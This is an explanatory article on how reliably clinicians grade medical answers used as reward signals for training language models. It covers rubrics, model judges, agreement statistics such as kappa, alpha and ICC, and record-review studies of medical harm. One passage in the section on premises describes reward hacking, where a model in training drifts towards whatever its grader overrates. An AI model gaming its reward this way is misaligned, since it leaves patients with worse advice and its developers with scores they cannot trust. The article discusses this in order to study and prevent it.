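# How reliable are clinicians' judgments as a reward signal for medical answers?

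## Why training on medical answers needs clinicians' grades

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to a figure from its developer, OpenAI, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn partly from reading text and partly from practice. During practice, the model writes answers, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that scored well.

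A program can score the answer to an arithmetic problem but not most medical answers, so developers ask clinicians either to grade the answers or to provide the material an automatic grader uses. Whether clinicians grade consistently enough for this is an old empirical question, since hospitals, courts and researchers have asked doctors to judge one another's work for decades.

### Training on a score

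Learning from scores in this way is called reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, describes a simple version. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. In mathematics it had to put its final result in a box, where a fixed rule could compare it with the known solution. In programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases, much as a software engineer runs unit tests. Training then compared each answer's score with the scores of the whole group:

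advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Say 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Answers with positive values become more likely next time, and those with negative values less likely. During training, the first version of the model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, without anyone having to read its answers.

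Only differences within the group matter here, so a grader who marks all 16 answers down by the same amount does no damage, because the mean falls too. The damage comes from marking down some answers but not others that are equally bad.

### When no program can check the answer

A parent writes that a ten-week-old has a temperature of 38.2 °C but is feeding well. The model replies that the parent can wait until morning.

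The reply has no single final answer to check against an answer key. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a paper on training medical models, explains that an open-ended medical answer may be partly correct or incomplete, or may contain an error with clinical consequences, and that no simple test can tell these cases apart. Waiting to see what happens to the baby would not help much either. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Infant Fever* notes that most fevers in babies aged 8 to 60 days do not lead to severe illness, so a program that scored the reply by the baby's outcome would reward it most of the time, even if the advice was bad.

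Some medical tasks allow automatic checks. Multiple-choice exam questions have answer keys, though Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) object in *Health-SCORE* that these questions reduce clinical reasoning to picking one option. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a test in which models work inside simulated patient records. A program can check whether the record ends up in the right state, but the reasoning and written notes need another kind of grader.

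Without a checker, developers can ask people which answer they prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings by giving each answer to a prompt a score. The difference between two answers' scores estimates the log odds that a person would prefer the first, so if people favour it three times out of four, the difference should be about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). The main model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model can score far more answers than people could read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

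A reward model can only be as consistent as the people whose judgments it is trained on. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices correctly predicted the other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time.

The other way is to break "a good answer" into parts. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading one answer or a class of answers, and a model judge is a language model that does the grading in place of a clinician. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out, the judge marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not, and the reward is the weighted share:

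reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is the mark on a criterion and w is its weight. An arithmetic problem with a known answer is the special case where the only criterion is "matches the answer key".

### What a guideline can settle

A rubric for the reply about the feverish baby might have one criterion for telling the parent to get an urgent assessment and another for using a tone that suits a worried parent at night.

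The first can be checked against a clinical guideline. The *Recommendations* on fever in children under five from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) place any baby younger than three months with a temperature of 38 °C or higher in the high-risk group. When a professional assesses a high-risk child remotely, such as by telephone, and sees no immediate threat to life, the child should have an urgent face-to-face assessment within two hours. One high-risk feature is enough, so this applies even if the baby is feeding well. Two raters with the guideline in front of them should therefore both fail the advice to "wait until morning".

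Even so, the guideline leaves clinicians some room to disagree. NICE notes that certain vaccinations cause fever at this age, and a clinician might want the model to ask about them. The evidence for the two-hour rule was last reviewed in 2007, according to NICE's *Update information*. The rule is also English, and the American guideline only covers infants up to 60 days old. A ten-week-old is about 70 days old, so an American rater would have to base their argument on something else.

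There is no threshold to look up for tone. The reply has to worry the parent enough to leave the house, but be calm enough for them to take in the instructions. The rubrics behind *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a Chinese medical model, do cover communication and empathy. Physicians have also tried to put the standard into words. One principle in Lyu, Wang and colleagues' *ClinAlign* (2026) is to use "calm, non-alarmist language" where a serious cause cannot yet be ruled out. But a rater must still decide whether a particular sentence is calm.

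Choosing the weights also takes judgment. Gunjal and colleagues gave criteria labelled essential a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose urgent assessment is essential and tone is optional. A kind reply of "wait until morning" scores 0.3/1.3, or 0.23, and a brusque "take the baby in now" scores 0.77. If someone relabels tone as important, the scores become 0.41 and 0.59. The safer reply still scores higher, but its lead drops from 0.54 to 0.18. No guideline specifies which weighting is correct.

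### Where clinicians enter

Clinicians can grade answers or say which of two is better. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. That averages about 2,700 per physician, even if only one physician read each response. According to the company's earlier announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), physicians' feedback helped shape how urgently the model urges people to see a clinician and how clearly it communicates. These are close to the two criteria in the fever example.

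Lyu and colleagues show why developers pay for clinicians' preferences when ordinary users give theirs for free. They had three physicians judge each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions on which users had already stated a preference. The physicians' choices matched the users' only 60% to 64% of the time. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Clinicians therefore do apply a standard of their own, but they agreed with each other only modestly more often than with users. Their agreement with each other was also no higher than that among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors on general tasks.

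Clinicians' judgments also enter training through rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), HealthBench, OpenAI's main public test of health answers, uses 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations. Writing that many criteria is expensive, so developers look for ways to reduce the work. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues condensed part of the HealthBench criteria into 29 reusable ones. Lyu and colleagues had a language model draft each rubric, one physician correct it and another approve the result. The work took 632 hours for 7,034 cases, or under five and a half minutes per case, shared between at least two physicians. Approving a competent draft in that time tests judgment less than writing the criteria from scratch, and two physicians who accept the same draft have not reached its contents independently.

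Clinicians also supply examples from which a model judge learns to grade. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) built a judge called PrecepTron by adjusting an open model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. On one diagnostic task, 93 scored answers to two cases raised the judge's agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. This method needs little grading from physicians, but it also passes the habits of a few graders into every score the judge gives.

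Finally, checking the judge also requires clinicians' grades. Buckley and colleagues assembled 9,217 scores from 11 physicians and, for each task, compared how often a judge agreed with physicians with how often physicians agreed with one another. On published diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the best general-purpose judge reached 87% agreement, compared with 92% among physicians. On another set of diagnostic cases, the best judge performed at "physician level", with 68% agreement compared with 67% among physicians, who therefore disagreed with one another on about one answer in three.

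Published safety figures also depend on such references. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported a study in *Nature Medicine* in which ChatGPT Health failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians considered emergencies. According to Fierce Healthcare, an OpenAI executive later told reporters that the company's latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should. The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because both the models and the test had changed. But computing either figure requires someone to decide first which cases were emergencies.

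### Who does the grading

The panels in published research are small. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies from 2023 to July 2025 in which people graded language models' answers on health. Panels had five members or fewer in 47 of the studies, including 22 with only one or two. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from the same specialty. "Reliability" in the title refers to the trustworthiness of the answers. In the study of measurement, it has a narrower meaning, the share of variation in grades that reflects real differences between the items graded.

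A panel drawn from one specialty will probably agree more than a mixed one, because its members have similar training and read the same literature, but people outside the specialty may not share their judgments. For example, paediatricians, family doctors and emergency physicians see different groups of babies with fever. Some panels also graded qualities that clinicians have no special authority to judge. Yang, Ko and Woo point to studies in which clinicians but no patients decided whether an answer was comprehensible or empathetic.

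Researchers mostly designed their own instruments. Five-point scales appeared in 24 studies and researchers' own rubrics in 23, while only two studies used a previously validated instrument on its own. Five studies did not define the qualities their raters scored. "Usefulness" meant relevance in one study and completeness or clarity in another. The limitation the studies reported most often was their raters' subjectivity.

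These were evaluations of finished models, and a developer's training panel can be far larger. But a larger panel can still put only a few readers on each answer. Lyu and colleagues drew on 111 physicians to refine their rubrics, and each pair of answers still got three votes.

### Four premises

Training on clinicians' grades makes sense if four things are true.

1. Clinicians usually give the same grade. Shown the reply to the parent, most of them would fail it on urgency, and most would mark its tone alike.

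2. Where they differ, the differences average out. If one paediatrician is severe about tone after a long shift and another is generous, the mean of several grades will be closer to the mark than either. If they differ because one of them thinks frightening a parent is a price worth paying and the other does not, a larger panel will only measure how many doctors hold each view.

3. What they agree on is right. A panel can be unanimous and mistaken, and a judge that learns from a lenient panel learns its leniency. Buckley and colleagues suspect this behind one generous score that PrecepTron gave. For urgency the guideline offers some check from outside the panel. For tone there is none, unless someone asks parents.

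4. The remaining error is small enough to train against. This asks more of the grades than evaluation does, because a model in training drifts towards whatever the grader overrates, a failure called reward hacking. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its mathematics and coding training for this reason. For general questions it had to use them, and it confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, having found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

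## How agreement between raters is measured

When physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study compared two answers, any two physicians chose the same one about 70% of the time. This measure, the share of items to which two raters give the same grade, is called percent agreement. The 70% is hard to judge on its own because two people tossing coins would have agreed half the time. Statisticians have proposed many coefficients that account for chance agreement, and *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) mentions a comparison of 43 of them. The choice matters because the same set of grades can look nearly worthless under one common coefficient and good under another.

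### Allowing for chance

Chance agreement depends on how many grades there are and how often raters use each one. Two raters who pick at random between two grades agree half the time, and with three grades they agree a third of the time. Chance agreement is higher when raters use one grade much more often than the others. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the example of a panel that judged whether caesarean sections for fetal distress had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. If each reviewer had called 80% of the operations appropriate at random, pairs would have agreed on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so some pairs may have done no better than chance, but we can't tell without knowing the share of operations that reviewers actually rated appropriate.

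The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to take chance out of the figure:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could exceed chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. To estimate chance agreement, the formula uses how often each rater gives each grade to calculate how often they would match if their choices were unrelated.

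Suppose two physicians grade 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They both accept 40, both reject 40, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. Agreement is 80%. Each physician accepts half of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now suppose most of the answers are good. The physicians both accept 78, both reject 2 and again disagree on 20, with each accepting 10 of those. Agreement is still 80%, but each physician now accepts 88 answers. Chance agreement rises to 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.789, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.05.

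Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 and called it a paradox. It is less puzzling when we look at the rejected answers. In the first batch, each physician rejected 50 answers, including 40 that both rejected. In the second batch, each rejected 12, including only 2 that both rejected. The physicians agree so often on the second batch because most of its answers are good, but they hardly agree about which ones are bad.

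Artstein and Poesio show in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) that when both raters reject equally often, kappa is the probability that the second rater rejects an answer the first has rejected, minus the probability that the second rejects an answer the first has accepted. That is 80% minus 20% in the first batch, and 17% minus 11% in the second. They consider the low value justified because reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart, and raters who accept nearly everything without much thought will also agree most of the time.

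### The coefficients that avoid the paradox

Other statisticians think kappa's estimate of chance is wrong. The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, fixes chance agreement at 0.5 for two grades, regardless of how often the raters use each grade. It equals 2 × agreement − 1, which is 0.60 for both batches.

Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula with a different chance term. With two grades, the term is 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the raters accept. It is 0.50 when they accept half the answers and shrinks as one grade becomes dominant. AC1 is therefore 0.60 in the first batch. In the second, the chance term is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.211, and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.211) / (1 − 0.211) = 0.75. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports that Gwet objects to kappa because kappa's chance term can range from 0 to 1, when it should never exceed 0.5.

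A third batch helps in choosing between them. Both physicians accept 80 answers, each rejects 10 that the other accepts, and they never reject the same answer.

| Both accept / both reject / split | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 78 / 2 / 20 | 80% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 80 / 0 / 20 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

AC1 is highest in the batch where the physicians never agree that an answer is bad. This is defensible if AC1 is used to estimate how often a second physician would give the same grade, but it makes AC1 a poor guide when the grades are meant to catch bad answers, as they usually are for a safety criterion. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a paper on agreement statistics, cites a warning by Vach and Gerke (2023) that AC1 can't simply be substituted for kappa, because it uses a different model of chance and so estimates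 a different quantity.

PABAK can also overstate agreement on longer scales, because its general form sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of grades, including grades that nobody uses. If two physicians using a five-point scale only ever give 4 or 5, and each chooses between them by tossing a coin, they agree half the time. The formula sets chance agreement at 0.2, so the coefficient is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.38, even though both physicians are guessing. This matters in practice because five-point scales are common in evaluations of medical answers.

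Kappa's critics are right that it can be unstable. If the physicians in the second batch had both rejected 5 of the 100 answers instead of 2, and had still split on 20, agreement would have stayed at 80% while kappa rose from 0.05 to 0.22. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, reports an extreme case in which kappa was exactly 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label. This follows from the formula, because if one rater accepts everything, observed and chance agreement both equal the share that the other rater accepts.

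Skewed grades are common in medical data too. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) had three medical students grade 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about a hospital stay. Pairs of students agreed 83.8% of the time on whether an answer addressed the question, with a kappa of 0.545. They agreed 78.1% of the time on whether it used the evidence in the patient's notes properly, but kappa was 0.236. Given the shares of each label, chance would have produced about 64% agreement on the first question and 71% on the second, so the students exceeded chance by 19 points and 7 points. Skew can even make kappa lower where raters agree more often. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, by Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), ten German physicians agreed more often about one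 model's answers than another's (89.1% against 82.9%), but kappa was lower for the first model's (0.618 against 0.656).

It is sensible to publish percent agreement, kappa and the share of each grade together, because readers can then calculate the other measures of agreement, including how often a second physician confirmed the first one's rejections.

### Raters who lean in different directions

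Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second oddity, which is that kappa can rise when raters differ more in how often they accept answers. Suppose two physicians agree on 80 answers out of 100 and each accepts 60. Kappa is 0.58. If one accepts 60 and the other accepts 40, and they still agree on 80, kappa rises to 0.62, although one physician is now more lenient. Raters with opposite leanings would agree less often by chance, so the same observed agreement exceeds chance agreement by more.

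Hayes and Krippendorff think this disqualifies kappa as a measure of reliability, since a consistent difference between raters is a form of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio are less critical, and compare the case to an investor who consults an optimist and a pessimist about shares. The two seldom agree, but when they do, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. But to measure whether other raters would reproduce the grades, they too recommend coefficients that pool all the raters' grades before estimating chance agreement.

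The best known of these is Fleiss' kappa, which works for any number of raters and measures observed agreement by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If two of three physicians accept an answer and the third rejects it, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the answer contributes one third to observed agreement. Chance agreement is calculated from the overall share of each grade, pooled across raters. Using a separate share for each rater usually makes little difference in practice, and Artstein and Poesio show that the difference shrinks as raters are added.

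### When some disagreements are worse than others

Kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a scale from "safe" through "minor error" to "dangerous", that is unreasonable, since a split between the first two grades matters less than a split between the first and the last. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives each kind of disagreement a weight and compares the total with what chance would produce:

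weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / chance weighted disagreement)

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, give a clinical example in which a neurologist in New Orleans and another in Winnipeg read the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and classified them as having certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists put only 64 patients (43%) in the same class. Unweighted kappa, calculated from the table, is 0.21. If each disagreement is weighted by the number of steps between the two classes, kappa is 0.38. If it is weighted by the square of that number, so that "certain" against "doubtful" counts nine times as much as "certain" against "probable", kappa is 0.52. Kappa rises for the same diagnoses because most of the disagreements were a single step, and squaring the weights makes these count less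 relative to larger disagreements.

In 70 of the 85 disagreements, the Winnipeg neurologist chose the more certain diagnosis. This pattern is visible in the table, but none of the three values reflects it.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, to scales of any kind and to data with gaps, which suits large grading projects where each physician sees only some of the answers. Its form is:

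alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the disagreement between pairs of grades drawn at random from all the grades, regardless of which item each belonged to. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a small case in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on 4 of the 10. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, so two labels drawn at random differ 44.2% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, which means the observers' agreement was barely better than chance even though they agreed on 60% of the items.

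For scales, alpha weights disagreements by the distance between grades, much like weighted kappa, and the choice of distance can greatly change the result. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers read newspaper articles and rate how likely a political candidate seemed to win on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the points were treated as ordered but 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated labels, because most disagreements were only one point apart.

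Alpha falls below zero when raters disagree more than would be expected by chance. In the third batch of answers, each physician rejected ten answers, all of which the other accepted, and alpha is −0.11. Krippendorff names two causes of negative values, systematic disagreement and sampling error. Systematic disagreement could arise if one physician gave high marks for reassurance and the other for caution, so that one physician's best answers were the other's worst. If two raters rank the answers in opposite order, alpha can approach −1. A slightly negative value from ten or twenty answers may be due only to sampling error.

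### One rater or the average of several

For numerical grades, medical studies usually report reliability as the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from raters)

A single-rater ICC of 0.27 means that 27% of the variation in individual grades comes from differences between the answers. The other 73% comes from differences between raters and from day-to-day inconsistency in each rater's grading.

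Averaging helps because the raters' errors partly cancel. With three raters the error variance falls to a third, so the reliability of the average is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.73/3) = 0.53. Two British psychologists, Charles Spearman and William Brown, published the general rule separately in 1910:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. Turned round, the formula gives the number of raters needed for a target R:

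k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

If one rater's reliability is 0.27, it takes eleven raters to reach 0.80 (0.80 × 0.73 / (0.27 × 0.20) = 10.8) and 25 to reach 0.90. If one rater's reliability is 0.60, three raters are enough to reach 0.80. The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are unrelated. Whether averaging works as well in practice as the formula predicts has to be tested.

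An ICC of 0.80 can describe the reliability of one physician's grades, or of the average grade from eleven physicians who are much less reliable individually. Papers write ICC(1,1) for a single rater and ICC(1,k) for the average of k raters, but summaries often omit this notation. Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha, also measures the reliability of an average. Hayes and Krippendorff accept it for that purpose but reject it as a measure of whether raters agree.

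*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a paper on scores from model judges, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4 and an ICC of 0.802 for the mean of a panel. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to 0.571 gives 0.80 for the mean of three annotators, so the two figures are consistent descriptions of the same annotators. The higher figure applies if a developer trains a model on panel means, and the lower one applies if the developer trains it on each annotator's grade separately.

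Using the ICC involves a second choice, between measuring consistency and measuring absolute agreement. Suppose one physician scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter colleague scores them 2, 3 and 4. Their scores always differ by one point, but they put the answers in the same order with the same gaps. The ICC for consistency, which ignores steady differences in severity, is 1. The ICC for absolute agreement, which counts those differences as error, is 0.67. DeepSeek's kind of training also ignores steady differences in severity, so consistency is the right version if one physician grades the whole group of answers. If different physicians grade different answers in the group, the stricter physician's answers get lower scores because of who graded them, so absolute agreement is the right version.

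The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. With the raters' error variance held at 1, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.80, if the answers vary widely, with a variance of 4. If the answers are fairly similar, with a variance of 0.25, the same rating errors give an ICC of 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. This effect is similar to the kappa paradox, but for numerical ratings. A coefficient from a study mixing weak and strong models therefore probably overstates how reliably the raters would choose among 16 answers from one good model.

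### The words attached to the numbers

Researchers usually attach a verbal label to a coefficient. The most popular labels come from Landis and Koch, who needed consistent terms for discussing the two neurologists. They called values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that one example. On their scale, two specialists with a kappa of 0.21 had "fair" agreement, although they put 57% of patients in different classes.

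Domenic Cicchetti, a psychologist who also helped describe the paradox, proposed another scale with Sara Sparrow in 1981 for items in tests of everyday living skills. On this scale, agreement is "poor" below 0.40, "fair" from 0.40 to 0.59, "good" from 0.60 to 0.74, and "excellent" from 0.75. Clinical psychologists adopted it for judging their tests.

Krippendorff's thresholds come from content analysis, where researchers sort texts such as newspaper articles and speeches into categories and draw conclusions from the counts. According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, researchers should reject data with an alpha below 0.667 and can usually treat data as reliable from 0.800. Values in between support only tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff first proposed the lower limit very cautiously and later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

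| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | Cicchetti | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Fair | Poor | Do not use |
| 0.45 | Moderate | Fair | Do not use |
| 0.65 | Substantial | Good | Do not use |
| 0.78 | Substantial | Excellent | Tentative conclusions |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Excellent | Reliable |

The scales differ because their makers had different purposes. Landis and Koch wanted to describe agreement, while Krippendorff wanted to know whether a researcher could safely rely on the data, often when a single coder would handle most of the material with nobody to catch errors. Training on physicians' grades seems closer to Krippendorff's case, although a developer who averages several grades can accept lower reliability from each physician. None of the scales is based on clinical consequences. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* makes the same criticism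 of Landis and Koch's labels and a close variant of them.

Authors also apply the labels loosely. Soni and Demner-Fushman call a kappa of 0.347 "moderate", but it is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Cicchetti's. The labels also do not carry over from one coefficient to another. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians' ratings for a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same ratings were "moderate" or "substantial" depending on the coefficient. The two coefficients differed more in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, where annotators judged only 11.8% of answers complete, with a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review for radiologists, says that Landis and Koch's labels are inappropriate for AC1.

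### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement and reliability do not guarantee each other. The strict physician and the lenient colleague were perfectly consistent because they ranked the three answers in the same order, yet they never gave an answer the same grade. The physicians who both accepted the same 78 of 100 answers had high agreement but almost no reliability. Neither property establishes validity, which is whether the grade measures what it is supposed to.

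If two physicians both accept "wait until morning" as advice for a feverish ten-week-old, they agree completely, but both are wrong by NICE's guideline. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* distinguishes three kinds of evidence, each stronger than the last. Stability means that a rater gives the same grade on a second reading. Replicability means that other raters, working independently from the same instructions, also give that grade. Accuracy means that the grade matches a trusted standard. Most medical answers have no trusted standard, so researchers settle for replicability.

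Measuring agreement requires raters who worked independently. Krippendorff warns that letting them discuss the instructions or settle doubts by consensus produces deceptively high agreement, as does choosing raters who know one another well. A coefficient calculated after such a discussion mainly reflects the discussion rather than the raters' independent judgments.

Reliability limits validity. Under the same assumption of unrelated errors, a grade's correlation with anything else, including benefit to the patient, cannot exceed the square root of the grade's reliability. That limit is 0.52 for a single grade with a reliability of 0.27 and about 0.90 for the average of eleven such grades. The actual correlation can be much lower if physicians attend to the wrong things.

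### Matching the coefficient to the use

When pass-or-fail grades are used in training one at a time, the relevant measure is Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for a single rater, along with percent agreement and the share of rejections that a second rater confirms. The same measures apply to rubric criteria, many of which nearly all answers meet or nearly all miss. For individual scores on a scale, the relevant measure is a single-rater intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) or an alpha with a distance function suited to the scale. For panel means, it is the ICC for an average of as many raters as the panel has.

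Agreement is simpler to measure when raters choose between two answers. If the developer shuffles the order, raters choose the first and second answers about equally often, so chance agreement is close to one half and the disputes over skew don't apply. The 70% agreement between Lyu and colleagues' physicians then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.40, and the 72.6% between Ouyang and colleagues' contractors to about 0.45.

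Noisy grades of individual answers can still be good enough to compare whole systems. Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked 28 systems on how well they answered the question, once using all three students' grades and once using only one grade per answer. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, although the kappa for individual grades was 0.347. The rankings shared some data, which raises the correlation, but averaging each system's score over 100 cases also cancelled much of the noise. Averaging helps a reward signal less, because training has to distinguish between individual answers to the same question.

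*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether a model judge can stand in for a clinician by adding the model to the human raters and calculating Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed group. If the model grades as the human raters do, alpha should stay about the same, but this doesn't show whether the human ratings were correct.

No agreement coefficient predicts how well a model will learn from the grades, so training on grades from two panels with the same kappa can give very different results. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta (2008) in which learning algorithms performed well with very unreliable labels when the disagreements had no pattern, but poorly with quite reliable labels when the disagreements had a pattern the algorithms could learn.

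## Judging harm and preventability from medical records

Since the 1970s, researchers have asked physicians to read hospital records and judge whether medical care injured the patient. The task is similar to grading an AI answer, because the physician reads an account of someone else's decision and judges whether it was good enough, usually without an answer key. Unlike an AI answer, though, the record also shows how the patient fared. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, still call record review the gold standard for research on medical error. They add that algorithms that detect harm automatically are built on reviewers' clinical judgments, so the reviewers' mistakes can end up in those algorithms.

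### How two-stage review works

Most large studies follow the design of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) reported in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*. The researchers looked for adverse events, which are injuries that result from medical care rather than the patient's disease and that prolong the hospital stay or leave the patient disabled at discharge.

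Few admissions involve such an injury, so nurses or trained record analysts first check each record for triggers, which are signs that something may have gone wrong. Physicians read only the records with at least one trigger. *Direct medical costs of adverse events in Dutch hospitals* lists the 18 triggers that Dutch nurses used, including an unplanned return to the operating room, an infection acquired in hospital, an unexpected death and letters that point to litigation. The last of the 18 covers any other undesirable outcome.

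One or two physicians then read each record that has a trigger. They rate how confident they are that care caused an injury, usually on a scale from 1 (no evidence) to 6 (virtually certain), where 4 means slightly more likely than not. If they think an injury occurred, they judge how badly it disabled the patient and whether it was preventable (different care would have avoided it) or negligent (the care fell below the standard expected of physicians in that community). Reviewers are trained and use a form as a guide, but they have no fixed list of requirements to mark as met or not met, so this is a type of implicit review.

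Brennan and colleagues give examples of how these judgments can differ. One patient had a stroke during angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. The physicians had good reason to do the procedure and did it in the standard way, so the stroke was an adverse event but not a negligent one. Another patient, a middle-aged man, had rectal bleeding. His physician examined only the lowest part of the bowel, found nothing and reassured him. Twenty-two months later he turned out to have colon cancer that had spread. The reviewers called this a negligent adverse event.

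In the second case, it is hard to describe what happened without judging what the physician should have done. The physician did not cause the cancer, so the injury was the delay in finding it. That delay counts as an injury from medical care only if a competent physician would have looked further.

### The Harvard study's own reliability test

The Harvard study used records from 51 hospitals in New York State in 1984. Analysts found triggers in 7,817 of 30,195 records, about a quarter. Supervisors rescreened a small sample, and by their standard the analysts had caught 89% of the records that needed a closer look. Two physicians then independently read each of 7,743 records. An injury counted as an adverse event if their average confidence was at least 4, and a supervising physician settled disagreements. The researchers estimated that adverse events occurred in 3.7% of admissions across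 the state and negligent ones in 1.0%.

To test reliability, a second team reviewed all 318 records with triggers from two of the hospitals. The two teams agreed on whether there had been an adverse event in 89% of records, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed on negligence in 93% of records, but kappa was only 0.24, because they seldom found negligence in the same records. One team found it in 13 records and the other in 16, with only four in common. The teams found adverse events in 48 and 56 records, with 35 in common.

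Brennan and colleagues defended the negligence figures in several ways. Kappa rose to 0.49 when any evidence of negligence counted, rather than only a better-than-even chance of it. The intraclass correlation for the full confidence scale was 0.41. The test also compared only two teams, and agreement had been better in an earlier pilot with more physicians. These points are reasonable, but even the higher figures are too low to justify trusting one physician's verdict on one patient.

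Finally, they argued that the overall estimate was probably accurate because the two teams found similar rates of negligence. But similar rates show only that the teams were about equally strict. Two teams that each picked 15 records at random would also have matched on the total.

### How much reviewers differ

*Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio et al., 1996) examined 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians from the New York study. Both physicians found an adverse event in 757 cases (10%). In 971 cases (12.9%), they were in extreme disagreement about whether one had occurred. So when at least one physician was convinced that care had injured a patient, there was a good chance that the other found no such injury.

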